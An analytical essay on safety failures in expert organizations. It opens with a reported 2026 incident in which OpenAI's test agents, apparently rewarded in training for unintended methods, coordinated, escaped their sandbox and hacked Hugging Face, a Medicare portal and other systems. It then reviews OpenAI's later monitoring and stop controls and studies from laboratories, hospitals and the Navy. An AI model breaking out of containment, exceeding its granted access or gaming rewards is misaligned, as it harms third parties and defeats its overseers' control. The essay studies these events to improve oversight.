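OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." Some tasks were probably impossible, the agents kept trying anyway, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training probably made matters worse, because it had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods OpenAI had not intended.

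In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident "a major security operational failure". Designers of modern sandboxes assume that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make this assumption, even though it was testing a model trained to find security flaws.

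Horatau's argument about the design is convincing. Attackers commonly escape sandboxes through previously unknown flaws, so such flaws explain the escape but do not excuse the lack of a second barrier. But the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views can be right, because ordinary precautions could have limited this incident even if they cannot contain every future model.

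In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, as Sabin reports. This suggests that weak containment was common in the industry, but without a count of each company's tests, it does not show which companies were more careful.

### Missing knowledge, ignored warnings or unclear responsibility?

Lack of knowledge explains part of the failure. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the software flaws, and few people would have predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organize an attack. But about ten years earlier, OpenAI had published research on models that cheat to earn rewards. The ExploitGym paper had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. And about six weeks before the break-in, a team at the company had seen agents reach the internet.

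On 27 June, responders investigated the alert but misjudged it, so "ignored warnings" is not quite accurate. The phrase may fit the May team better, but there is too little information to tell.

Unclear responsibility is the best-supported explanation. By 5 July, three groups had each seen part of the problem, and the leaders who decided how to respond did not have the whole picture. OpenAI's plan promises to specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can pause or restart a test. This promise matches a gap in the timeline, which makes it better evidence than the clearer rules companies often promise after an accident, whatever its cause. OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

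OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its shorter account than in its technical report. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter account it uses "should have".

Neither account explains why the May observation went no further, or what the on-call responders had heard about it by 27 June. Production pressure is a plausible cause, but the accounts provide no direct evidence of it and do not discuss whether deadlines or competition affected the decision to continue. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that the technical report showed little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI had limited that report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

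METR's outside review did not fill this gap. Its team spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would require interviews with staff, among other kinds of access (The Decoder).

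The incident provides little evidence about individual brilliance, because OpenAI has not said how senior or skilled the people who saw the warnings were, or whether any of them wanted to stop the tests. The timeline does show that a company capable of building some of the world's most advanced models did not get an important warning from one team to another.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents

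OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to the break-in there, and it told the public the next day. Its handling of other incidents is more questionable.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending reportedly gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program (AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*). If OpenAI's staff knew of the breach in June, they should have told the Australian government then, but if the company discovered it only when it searched old records after July, poor monitoring would explain most of any delay.

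Another case offers better evidence of a failure to report. Agents from OpenAI had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed OpenAI employees admitted they had known about it for weeks. Even the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in became public only in August, in a conference talk that OpenAI gave after the organizers approached it, according to Fortune (2026).

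Part of the problem may have been how OpenAI classified incidents. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running disclosures, that it at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later saw the break-in as one result of a wider problem, the tendency of models to resort to unacceptable methods when a task is hard. Staff who were looking for security breaches might not have thought to report an agent that merely behaved strangely. Similarly, the leader of the CDC's flu team had seen nothing to report because the virus had stayed in containment.

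### What had changed by December

OpenAI promised stronger isolation, wider monitoring, training that discourages this behavior, and a central process for handling incidents. Under its clearest new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test had continued because responders saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, much like the Soviet experimenters' principle of treating every unmeasured system as critical.

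OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks for its latest models intended for release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned training run of that type remained on hold. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such runs, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to make this documentation as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

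By late October OpenAI had built offline training environments and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed training. These findings are good evidence that the company tested its new barriers seriously, but they cannot show that the models found every gap.

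OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review, followed by a human response. In August, OpenAI announced a rule requiring it to monitor models' written reasoning in all evaluations and in all training of the kind it had paused. The rule applies when models use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the break-in. On 9 November, the company announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which matches a promise in its August plan.

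日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now halts automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet during training. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Being able to stop a model that quickly would have saved some time on 19 July, but most of the five and a half hours probably went into working out what was happening. It would probably not have helped on 27 June, because the on-call responders advised that the test need not stop.

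Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI carried out its reforms comes from OpenAI. The METR review in August did not examine the planned fixes.

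## Studies that count safe workers as well as accidents

Accident investigators mostly describe people who were present when something went wrong. Other researchers have looked for broader evidence on whether expertise protects people. They usually use education, job title or years of experience as a proxy for expertise.

### Exposure reports from Canada

Licensed laboratories in Canada must report any incident that exposes someone to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, along with the person's role, education and experience. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024. Technicians made up 74.5% of them, students 10.7% and researchers 3.1%. About 4% had a medical degree, a doctorate or a postdoctoral fellowship.

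These shares do not show who is careful, because nobody collects figures on how many people work in the laboratories in each role. If technicians do more than three-quarters of the work, they have fewer exposures than their share of the work would predict. The reports also identify the people exposed, who may not have made the mistake. The average incident affected about two people, so some were probably bystanders.

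The data do allow one kind of rate, the share of exposed people who had a known or suspected infection:

| Role | People exposed | Infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 788 | 21 | 2.7% |
| Students | 113 | 8 | 7.1% |
| Researchers | 33 | 2 | 6.1% |
| Supervisors and managers | 20 | 1 | 5.0% |

Differences of this size between roles would arise by chance about one time in six. Infected people had a median of 4.5 years' experience and the rest had 8, but Tran and colleagues considered the effect negligible.

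Differences in reporting could also explain the pattern. Some laboratories probably notice an exposure only when someone falls ill, and a laboratory that overlooks harmless exposures will seem to have a high infection rate. The route of exposure was unknown for 31% of the infected people but only 10% of the others, which fits this explanation.

An earlier report, however, *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), described nine incidents and found that most of the infected people were highly educated and experienced. With so few cases and no comparison group, it cannot show that education or experience raised the risk.

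El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents*, grouped 284 incidents by month and looked for features that went with a higher monthly total. The numbers of exposed students and technicians did not significantly predict the total after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and neither did median experience when tested separately. Each mention of a problem with written procedures was associated with a monthly total about 13% higher, and each mention of "human interaction", which covers broken rules and honest slips, with one about 11% higher.

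This result is close to circular. A month with ten incidents will nearly always include more mentions of bad procedures than a month with two, whatever caused them. The finding on experience is also weak, because a monthly median hides differences between individuals. El Jaouhari and colleagues contrast it with widespread evidence that experience is related to the risk of errors.

They also cite a better-designed study, which compared laboratory workers who had caught *Brucella* with workers who had not. It found that a lack of standard procedures was a risk factor for infection.

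### Where rates exist

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.5 incidents per 1,000 laboratory licences in 2024, compared with an average of 55.5 in the previous eight years. The increase could be due to chance.

The differences between sectors were much larger. From 2016 to 2023, public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents a year per 1,000 licences, universities and hospitals about 107 each, and private companies about 12. Universities and hospitals had similar rates even though the people exposed were mainly students in universities and technicians in hospitals. But the number of licences is a poor measure of exposure to hazards, because one licence holder may do far more work than another. Companies may also do less dangerous work or report a smaller share of their incidents.

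Laboratories blamed human factors for 62% of the 2024 incidents. That category includes momentary lapses of concentration as well as knowingly skipped precautions, and only the skipped precautions are failures of safety discipline. The figure therefore cannot show how often discipline failed.

The US Federal Select Agent Program publishes the number of people approved to handle select agents. In 2024 there were 8,902, and registered institutions reported 83 releases, or about nine for every 1,000 approved people. A release can be a worker's exposure or an escape from primary containment, and none of those reported that year caused illness. Unregistered laboratories, which may come across a select agent while testing a patient's sample, reported another 190, but there is no matching count of their workers. The program does not break releases down by role or qualifications, so the rate for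 registered institutions cannot be used to test whether expertise helps.

Worldwide, there are counts of infections but not of the workers who avoided them. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections found in journals and online reports, eight of them fatal. It attributes 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, a category that includes poor training and the wrong protective equipment as well as bad technique. One *Salmonella* outbreak, mainly among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones, accounted for 109 of the cases. Without it, the share due to procedural errors falls to a little over half.

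The review also misses infections that were never reported in a suitable publication. It lists two laboratory infections with SARS in China, but investigators in Beijing eventually found four. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 cases, probably more because of better reporting and that one outbreak than because its laboratories were unusually careless.

### Doctors, nurses and clean hands

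Hospitals offer a more direct comparison. Doctors and nurses are supposed to clean their hands at the same moments, such as before touching a patient and after contact with blood, and observers can count how often they do. Doctors usually have longer training than nurses, and almost all of them know about infection.

*Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses* (2022) combined 105 studies from high-income countries. Nurses cleaned their hands on 52% of the occasions that required it and doctors on 45%. Most studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, but those with a low risk also showed a gap of about seven percentage points. Results varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital.

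Other sources show the same ranking at very different levels of compliance:

| Setting | Nurses | Doctors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 studies, high-income countries | 52% | 45% | 7 |
| One large hospital, 2026 | 81.6% | 72.6% | 9 |
| Australian health services, 2023 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 13 |
| Libya, before a training program | 45.1% | 40.3% | 5 |
| Libya, after the program | 75.9% | 68.4% | 8 |
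| Emergency departments, medians before programs | 17% | 11.5% | 6 |

The single-hospital figures are from *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* (2026). The Australian figures are from the National Hand Hygiene Initiative's *World Hand Hygiene Day* (2024), which covers 708,558 observed moments. *Impact of a multimodal hand hygiene intervention on methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus carriage* followed the Libyan staff, and *Hand hygiene practices for prevention of health care-associated infections* reviewed the emergency departments.

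The seven-point gap probably does not arise because nurses behave better when they know someone is watching. Observation does affect conduct, but in the 2022 review the gap was the same when observers worked in secret.

A more plausible explanation is that doctors do different tasks. In the single hospital, staff cleaned their hands 85% of the time after contact with blood or body fluids but only 50% of the time before touching a patient. If doctors' work includes more of the occasions that staff often neglect, doctors will score lower even if they are just as conscientious. Staff were also most careful when the danger to themselves was obvious, which suggests that self-interest is a limited safeguard.

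Compliance depends far more on specialty than on profession. *A Multifaceted Approach to the "Bare below the Elbow" Concept* summarizes earlier observations at a Geneva hospital, where compliance ranged from 87% among general practitioners to 23% among anesthesiologists. All of them were doctors, though comparing the two extremes exaggerates the contrast. Workload may be part of the reason, since another study summarized in the paper found worse compliance in intensive care and with patients who needed many procedures.

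Compliance also does not consistently fall as education rises. *Hand hygiene*, from Australia's health statistics agency (AIHW), lists rates of 94% for dentists, 89% for nurses and midwives, and 76% for both doctors and domestic staff. At the hospital in the 2026 study, the rate for support staff was only 39%.

Results on seniority within medicine are also mixed. Yow, Callery and Vearncombe (2011), in *Significant heterogeneity in hand hygiene compliance between different physician groups*, observed 1,292 occasions for hand hygiene at a Toronto hospital. Senior doctors complied 71% of the time, medical students 67%, and residents and fellows 61%. In Geneva, students tended to do better than qualified doctors. The higher compliance of Toronto's senior doctors compared with its residents is evidence against the idea that long experience regularly leads to contempt for precautions.

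Training programs made more difference to behavior than profession did. Compliance in Libya rose by about 31 points among nurses and 28 among doctors, several times the gap between the two professions. Median compliance in the emergency departments also rose, to 46% for nurses and 40% for doctors. Some of the gain may have come from closer attention during the studies, and the Libyan study had no comparison hospital to rule this out. Staff in one of the emergency departments had lost some of their initial improvement a year later.

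### What a correlation means in practice

Studies of other workplaces usually report correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two measures show no tendency to rise or fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If both measures follow bell curves, a person in the upper half on one has this chance of also being in the upper half on the other:

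P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance that someone in the upper half on one measure is also in the upper half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 70% |

A manager who hired only people who scored in the top half on a predictor that has a correlation of 0.2 with safety would do only slightly better than by hiring at random.

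The hospital results can be converted to the same scale by assuming that each comparison is between two groups of equal size. The gap between doctors and nurses in the 105 studies corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, and the Australian gap to 0.17. The difference between Toronto's senior doctors and its residents is about 0.11. The overall improvement in Libya is about 0.29, and the contrast between the two Geneva specialties is about 0.64.

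When accidents are rare, a weak correlation can reflect a large difference in risk. Suppose that 5% of workers have an accident each year, and that a measure of their workplace has a correlation of 0.2 with their underlying risk. About 8% of workers would have an accident in the riskiest fifth of workplaces, compared with 2.5% in the safest fifth. But the correlation between the measure and having an accident would be only about 0.09, because most high-risk workers have no accident in a given year. So an equally good predictor will usually look weaker in a study of accidents than in a study of behavior.

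### Safety knowledge, personality and climate

Researchers study safety climate more often than any other organizational trait. Safety climate is what workers believe their organization expects and rewards on safety. Researchers usually measure it by surveying workers, and may ask whether managers put safety ahead of output or whether supervisors correct dangerous habits. Management commitment and supervision are therefore hard to separate from climate.

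*Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), pooled the results of many studies to compare individual and organizational factors. Safety knowledge and the motivation to work safely were most strongly related to safe behavior, followed closely by safety climate. A work group's shared safety climate was most strongly related to accidents and injuries.

The two results are compatible because a worker's knowledge affects what that worker does, but an accident can also depend on colleagues, equipment and the danger of the job. Safety knowledge also differs from research expertise. The CDC's anthrax scientists specialized in detecting the bacterium but did not know that their chemical treatment could leave spores alive.

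*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (2015) tested personality and climate together. Climate accounted for most of the variation in safe behavior that the model could explain, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions) added a substantial share. The explained variation can still be a small part of the total. For example, if a model explained 20% of the differences between workers, climate might account for 12 percentage points and personality for 8.

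A correlation also does not show that training individuals will prevent accidents. Researchers writing for Sociology Lens, a sociology website, found only a weak link between programs aimed at individuals and fewer accidents at work. They thought workplace practices overrode what people knew and believed. Programs that rewarded safe behavior seemed to lose their effect when the rewards stopped. This fits the partial relapse in the emergency department, though neither finding shows that it is easy to change a workplace's climate lastingly.

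### Climate surveys before and after accidents

Suppose a worker loses a finger in March and the company surveys its staff in June. The staff will probably rate the company's commitment to safety lower than they would have in February. The survey will show a correlation between poor safety climate and injuries even if the climate in February had nothing to do with the accident.

Beus and colleagues (2010) point out in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that researchers often treated safety climate as a cause of injuries that had happened before they measured it. Studies that measure climate first are better evidence because a later accident cannot have influenced the survey answers. Their results can still be misleading, since a plant with dangerous machinery may have accidents both before and after the survey, and the earlier ones may affect the answers. The most convincing studies would also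 account for each workplace's earlier accidents and the hazards of its work.

Climate scores may also depend partly on the respondent's personality, which He et al. (2019) list among the possible sources of safety climate. For example, an anxious worker may rate the same supervisor lower than a relaxed colleague does. Averaging the answers of a whole group reduces this problem, which is one reason to give more weight to Christian and colleagues' finding on shared climate.

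Asking people about their own conduct adds another error. *Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices* compared doctors' estimates with counts from electronic soap and disinfectant dispensers:

| | Self-reported compliance | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 80% | 38% |
| Practice assistants | 89% | 51% |
| Nurse practitioners | 96% | 43% |

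The dispensers were fixed in rooms, so they may have recorded some uses under the wrong person, but the gaps are far too large for this to be likely to explain them all. The self-reports also ranked the groups incorrectly, with nurse practitioners first instead of practice assistants. When a survey measures both climate and behavior, workers who want to make their employer and themselves look good will inflate both, which creates a correlation between the two.

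### University laboratories

Many outstanding scientists work in universities, so evidence from universities bears more directly on the original question than evidence from factories. An earlier study cited by Tran and colleagues (2026) found that laboratory staff in government and industry wore laboratory coats and eye protection more often than staff at universities. In the Canadian data, 25% of the people exposed at universities were in incidents involving protective equipment, compared with 9% at public health laboratories and 3% at private companies. Universities most often blamed human factors, whereas hospitals and companies most often blamed their written procedures.

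These figures do not show that professors are careless. Students made up 45% of the people exposed at universities, and needles and other sharp objects were the most common route of exposure. Hospital laboratories do more repetitive work than university laboratories, and repetitive work is easier to standardize. The distinguished head of a university laboratory may also seldom handle the material, as was the case at Birmingham in 1978.

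Hospital research offers some evidence about the effect of the head's example. In *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, staff were much less likely to clean their hands if a colleague of equal or higher rank in the room had not done so. If the colleague had, staff were no more likely to clean their hands than people who entered alone. Compliance had also fallen after the hospital moved to a new building with more sinks. A senior person's bad example seems to spread more readily than a good one, though people who work together may also skip hand cleaning for the same reason, such as an emergency.

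Tran and colleagues cite another survey, of people who work with laboratory animals. Respondents thought protective equipment was important, but many did not believe that wearing it more consistently would reduce their risk.

### How expertise compares with the other predictors

Safety knowledge, motivation and safety climate are the best-supported predictors of safe behavior, and shared safety climate is the best-supported predictor of accidents. The evidence for personality is also fairly good, because the 2015 meta-analysis found an effect after allowing for climate. Written procedures have some support from the *Brucella* study, but much less from the Canadian monthly analysis.

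Evidence on the usual stand-ins for expertise is weaker and mixed. Doctors clean their hands less often than nurses, but dentists clean theirs more often than either. Senior doctors did better at this than residents in Toronto, while students tended to do better than qualified doctors in Geneva. The Canadian infections are only weak evidence that experience helps, because there were just 36 of them.

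None of these studies measured technical brilliance. Both ordinary and outstanding researchers can have a doctorate or 20 years' experience. Intelligence tests would come closer, but results from the general workforce might not apply to elite laboratories, where nearly everyone would score highly. If ability and careful work had a correlation of 0.2 among workers in general, the correlation would drop to about 0.1 in a laboratory whose staff varied half as much in ability.

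A study comparing outstanding researchers with ordinary ones at the same task would need sensors or unannounced observers to record what they did, because the Dutch doctors' estimates of their own conduct were so inaccurate.

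## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Without a direct comparison of outstanding and ordinary researchers, the seven cases can at least show which conditions recur when expert organizations fail.

| Case | Hazard understood? | Expert broke a known rule? | Engineered control? | Independent safety function? | Stop-work authority? | Production pressure? | Earlier warning? | Outside inspector? |
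|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb cores, 1945–1997 | Yes | Yes, in several accidents | Absent or bypassed in the fatal ones | Not at Los Alamos; unknown elsewhere | Informal in 1946; later unknown | Some haste | Yes | Unknown |
| Plutonium and uranium plants, 1953–1999 | By specialists, often not by operators | Yes, at Mayak in 1958 | Often missing before the mid-1960s | Specialists came later; independence unknown | Mostly unknown | Yes | Often | Absent or weak in several |
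| Birmingham, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Cabinet, too small for some work | No | Unknown | Mixed evidence | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| SARS laboratories, 2003–2004 | Virus yes, samples no | Apparently, in Taipei | Varied | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed in Taipei; otherwise unknown | Yes, after Singapore | Unknown before the infections |
| Los Alamos, 2011 | Not by the worker | A certified worker did | An unfastened bar | Specialist group, short of staff | Yes, but misapplied | None that day | Yes | Yes, without power to penalize |
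| CDC, 2014 | Flu yes, anthrax method no | Probably, with flu | Yes, but anthrax left it | Weak | Unknown | Flu yes, anthrax unknown | Yes, in 2006 | Partly self-policed |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Partly | Unknown | Sandbox with a shared weak point | Unknown | Apparently, but unused in June | Unknown | Yes | None known before the break-in |

Every row includes earlier warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several at OpenAI alone. But nobody has counted the warnings that were not followed by a failure, at these organizations or at safer ones, so a warning before each failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond Hugging Face and got into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

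The cases differ most in what people knew. Better knowledge could have prevented the CDC anthrax team's mistake, but it could have done little for Slotin, who already knew a safer way to do his demonstration.

Some of the biggest gaps in the comparison concern stop-work authority, because few investigators recorded who could have halted the work. OpenAI's row also contains little information. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check the findings, but neither fact shows whether anyone independent of the testing teams could have stopped the tests beforehand.

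### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can respond.

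Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could backfire by adding complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor whose core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

Most of the seven cases fit Perrow's theory badly. Slotin's experiment was tightly coupled, since the reaction grew faster than he could react, but his apparatus of two shells and a screwdriver was not complex. McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physical phenomenon in any of the 22 plant accidents, but they traced at least four to obscure process conditions and unplanned chemistry, which is closer to what Perrow described. OpenAI's incident fits best, because hundreds of agents combined software flaws and coordinated in ways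 that few people expected, but ordinary monitoring would probably have caught the problem sooner.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but think he was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backup parts or people). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Narrow vessels simplified the plants' problem, and the accident rate fell about tenfold in the same period.

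A defender of Perrow could reply that organizations often pass over simpler designs because complex, tightly coupled ones are more capable and efficient. The Soviet plants provide some support for this reply, since they chose wide vessels for the sake of production.

### High-reliability organizations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied peacetime aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. They credited the good records to backups for important tasks, learning from near misses and imagined failures, and leaders who valued safety as highly as performance. They also found that people close to a danger could act on it at once. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, adds careful recruitment and constant training to the list.

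On this view, accidents should happen where these habits are missing. Three cases fit this: the silence of Slotin's colleagues, the CDC's narrow response to its 2006 anthrax error, and the observation in May that never reached OpenAI's incident leaders. Backups have a poorer record. Before the Jemima accident, two people did the same calculation and made the same mistake. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

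They also question how these researchers chose their examples. Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Almost any hazardous organization still in business would pass this test. Even the Birmingham laboratory might have passed in July 1978, given how many dishes its staff handled.

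The organizations in these studies also worked under unusually favorable conditions. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather, and La Porte and Paula Consolini described people who worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects" of their operations. Researchers, by contrast, often work on things they do not yet understand.

Still, some of the habits don't require full knowledge. The Los Alamos workers in June 2026 paused without knowing whether the material in their glovebox was safe. Dulac and colleagues themselves think other organizations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture.

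The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, but junior crew may not order one to go ahead. This distinction matters for several of the cases. At Los Alamos in 2011, the engineer and the worker stopped, but then also put the rods back. Giving people authority to halt work is therefore much safer than giving them authority to fix the problem.

### Normalization of deviance

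The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed and seven people died. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after earlier flights, but because each shuttle had returned safely, they and their managers came to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, because insiders gradually stop noticing that they have departed from the standard.

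Birmingham fits the pattern of gradual drift well, since years without a known case among the staff made it seem safe to do smallpox work outside its designated room. At Tokaimura, the company had even written a departure from its license into its own procedure. But the CDC's anthrax team was using a new method, and the Los Alamos worker had never used that glovebox, so neither had had time to drift into an unsafe habit.

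The theory is easy to apply after the fact. Dulac and colleagues cite research showing that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their changes often make sense given the workload and time available. If safe organizations also deviate from procedure, finding deviations after an accident does not show that they caused it.

The best reply is that an auditor can check for drift before anything goes wrong, by looking at whether people have loosened a limit after each uneventful breach without doing any new analysis.

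### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the high-reliability research by examining how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had backups, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan still found many dangerous incidents, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He concluded that backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that political maneuvering and cover-ups had limited what people learned.

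Although no accidental nuclear war has happened, Sagan argued that the near misses still count against the system because individual common sense, rather than the planned safeguards, prevented disaster in some of them. A high-reliability researcher could respond that choosing and training sensible people is part of the system.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an organization can count on the right person being present at a dangerous moment. Near misses alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many such moments there were in total.

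### The US Navy's nuclear submarines

The seven cases are all failures, so they can't show whether successful organizations look different. The US Navy's nuclear submarines have expert staff, strong outside checks and a good safety record.

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, then the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan told Congress that at least one pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). During the submarine's last maintenance, the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, as many as it could without delaying the vessel, and found 14 percent of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine would have been substandard, but the Navy let it sail.

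Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. Other programs, led by an organization called Naval Reactors, handle reactor safety.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how SUBSAFE divides authority. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only from options that a separate technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office checks that both comply with the requirements. According to Sullivan, representatives of all three must be present when a submarine comes up for certification, and any of them can stop the process until an issue is resolved. Work without a signed record of the required tests does not count, no matter how well it was done or how respected the expert who did it.

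By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Leveson lists 15. The Navy has lost only one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sixty-one years after the Thresher sank, NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, said that no certified submarine had been lost.

The contrast is less striking for the years just before the reform. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list happened between 1946 and 1963, or one every six years. If the risk had stayed the same from 1946 to 2024, there would be about a 4 percent chance that at least three of the four losses in that period fell in the first 18 years. Leaving out 1963, because the loss of the Thresher that year prompted the reform, raises the chance to about 12 percent. Neither percentage is adjusted for changes in the number of submarines or their time at sea.

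The division of authority doesn't fully explain the safety record either. The safety and quality office became an independent organization only in 1985, and no certified submarine had sunk in the 22 years before that. Reviewers in the mid-1980s still found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", with people starting to treat standards as goals. Vaughan described the same drift, but here audits caught it before a submarine sank. In 2003 Naval Reactors held a seminar on the Challenger launch decision for 45 senior NASA managers.

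### Doubts about the Navy's record

Secrecy makes the record hard to check. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Navy began releasing declassified records on the Thresher only in September 2020, after a lawsuit. For the 57 years before that, outsiders had relied heavily on the Navy's own account.

The Scorpion sank with 99 people aboard. Leveson writes that the Navy, under Cold War pressure, had deferred the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections and shortened its overhaul. The program might not have saved it. Leveson thinks an exploding torpedo was the most likely cause, though NAVSEA lists the cause as unknown. Leaving the Scorpion out is reasonable when judging SUBSAFE's rules, but too generous to the Navy, which decided to send the submarine to sea without following them.

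A fraud in steel testing bears more directly on expertise. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes a metallurgist at the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings. Over 32 years she falsified results for more than 240 batches, about half of those the foundry produced for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines. The judge thought she believed she "knew better than those who set the standards". SUBSAFE relies on records, so a trusted expert who falsified them could get around it for decades. None of the submarines sank, perhaps because the designs had enough margin or because the weak steel was never stressed enough to fail.

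Sailors who trained reactor operators also cheated on their own qualification exams from 2007 or earlier until 2014. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators implicated 78 sailors, though the admiral in charge later cleared 32 of them. The Navy learned of the scheme when one sailor, worried by news of a similar Air Force scandal, told his superiors. Exchange Monitor mentions another case of cheating, by a submarine crew in 2010. The admiral said there was never any question that the reactors were being operated safely.

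These scandals weaken the idea that the Navy succeeds because its people are exceptionally disciplined. They weaken the case for its controls less, because the Navy had a good record with those controls in place even though some of its people cheated.

### Castle Bravo

Discipline in following known rules cannot protect people from a danger nobody has recognized. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* states that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT, while Brookings gives the prediction as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

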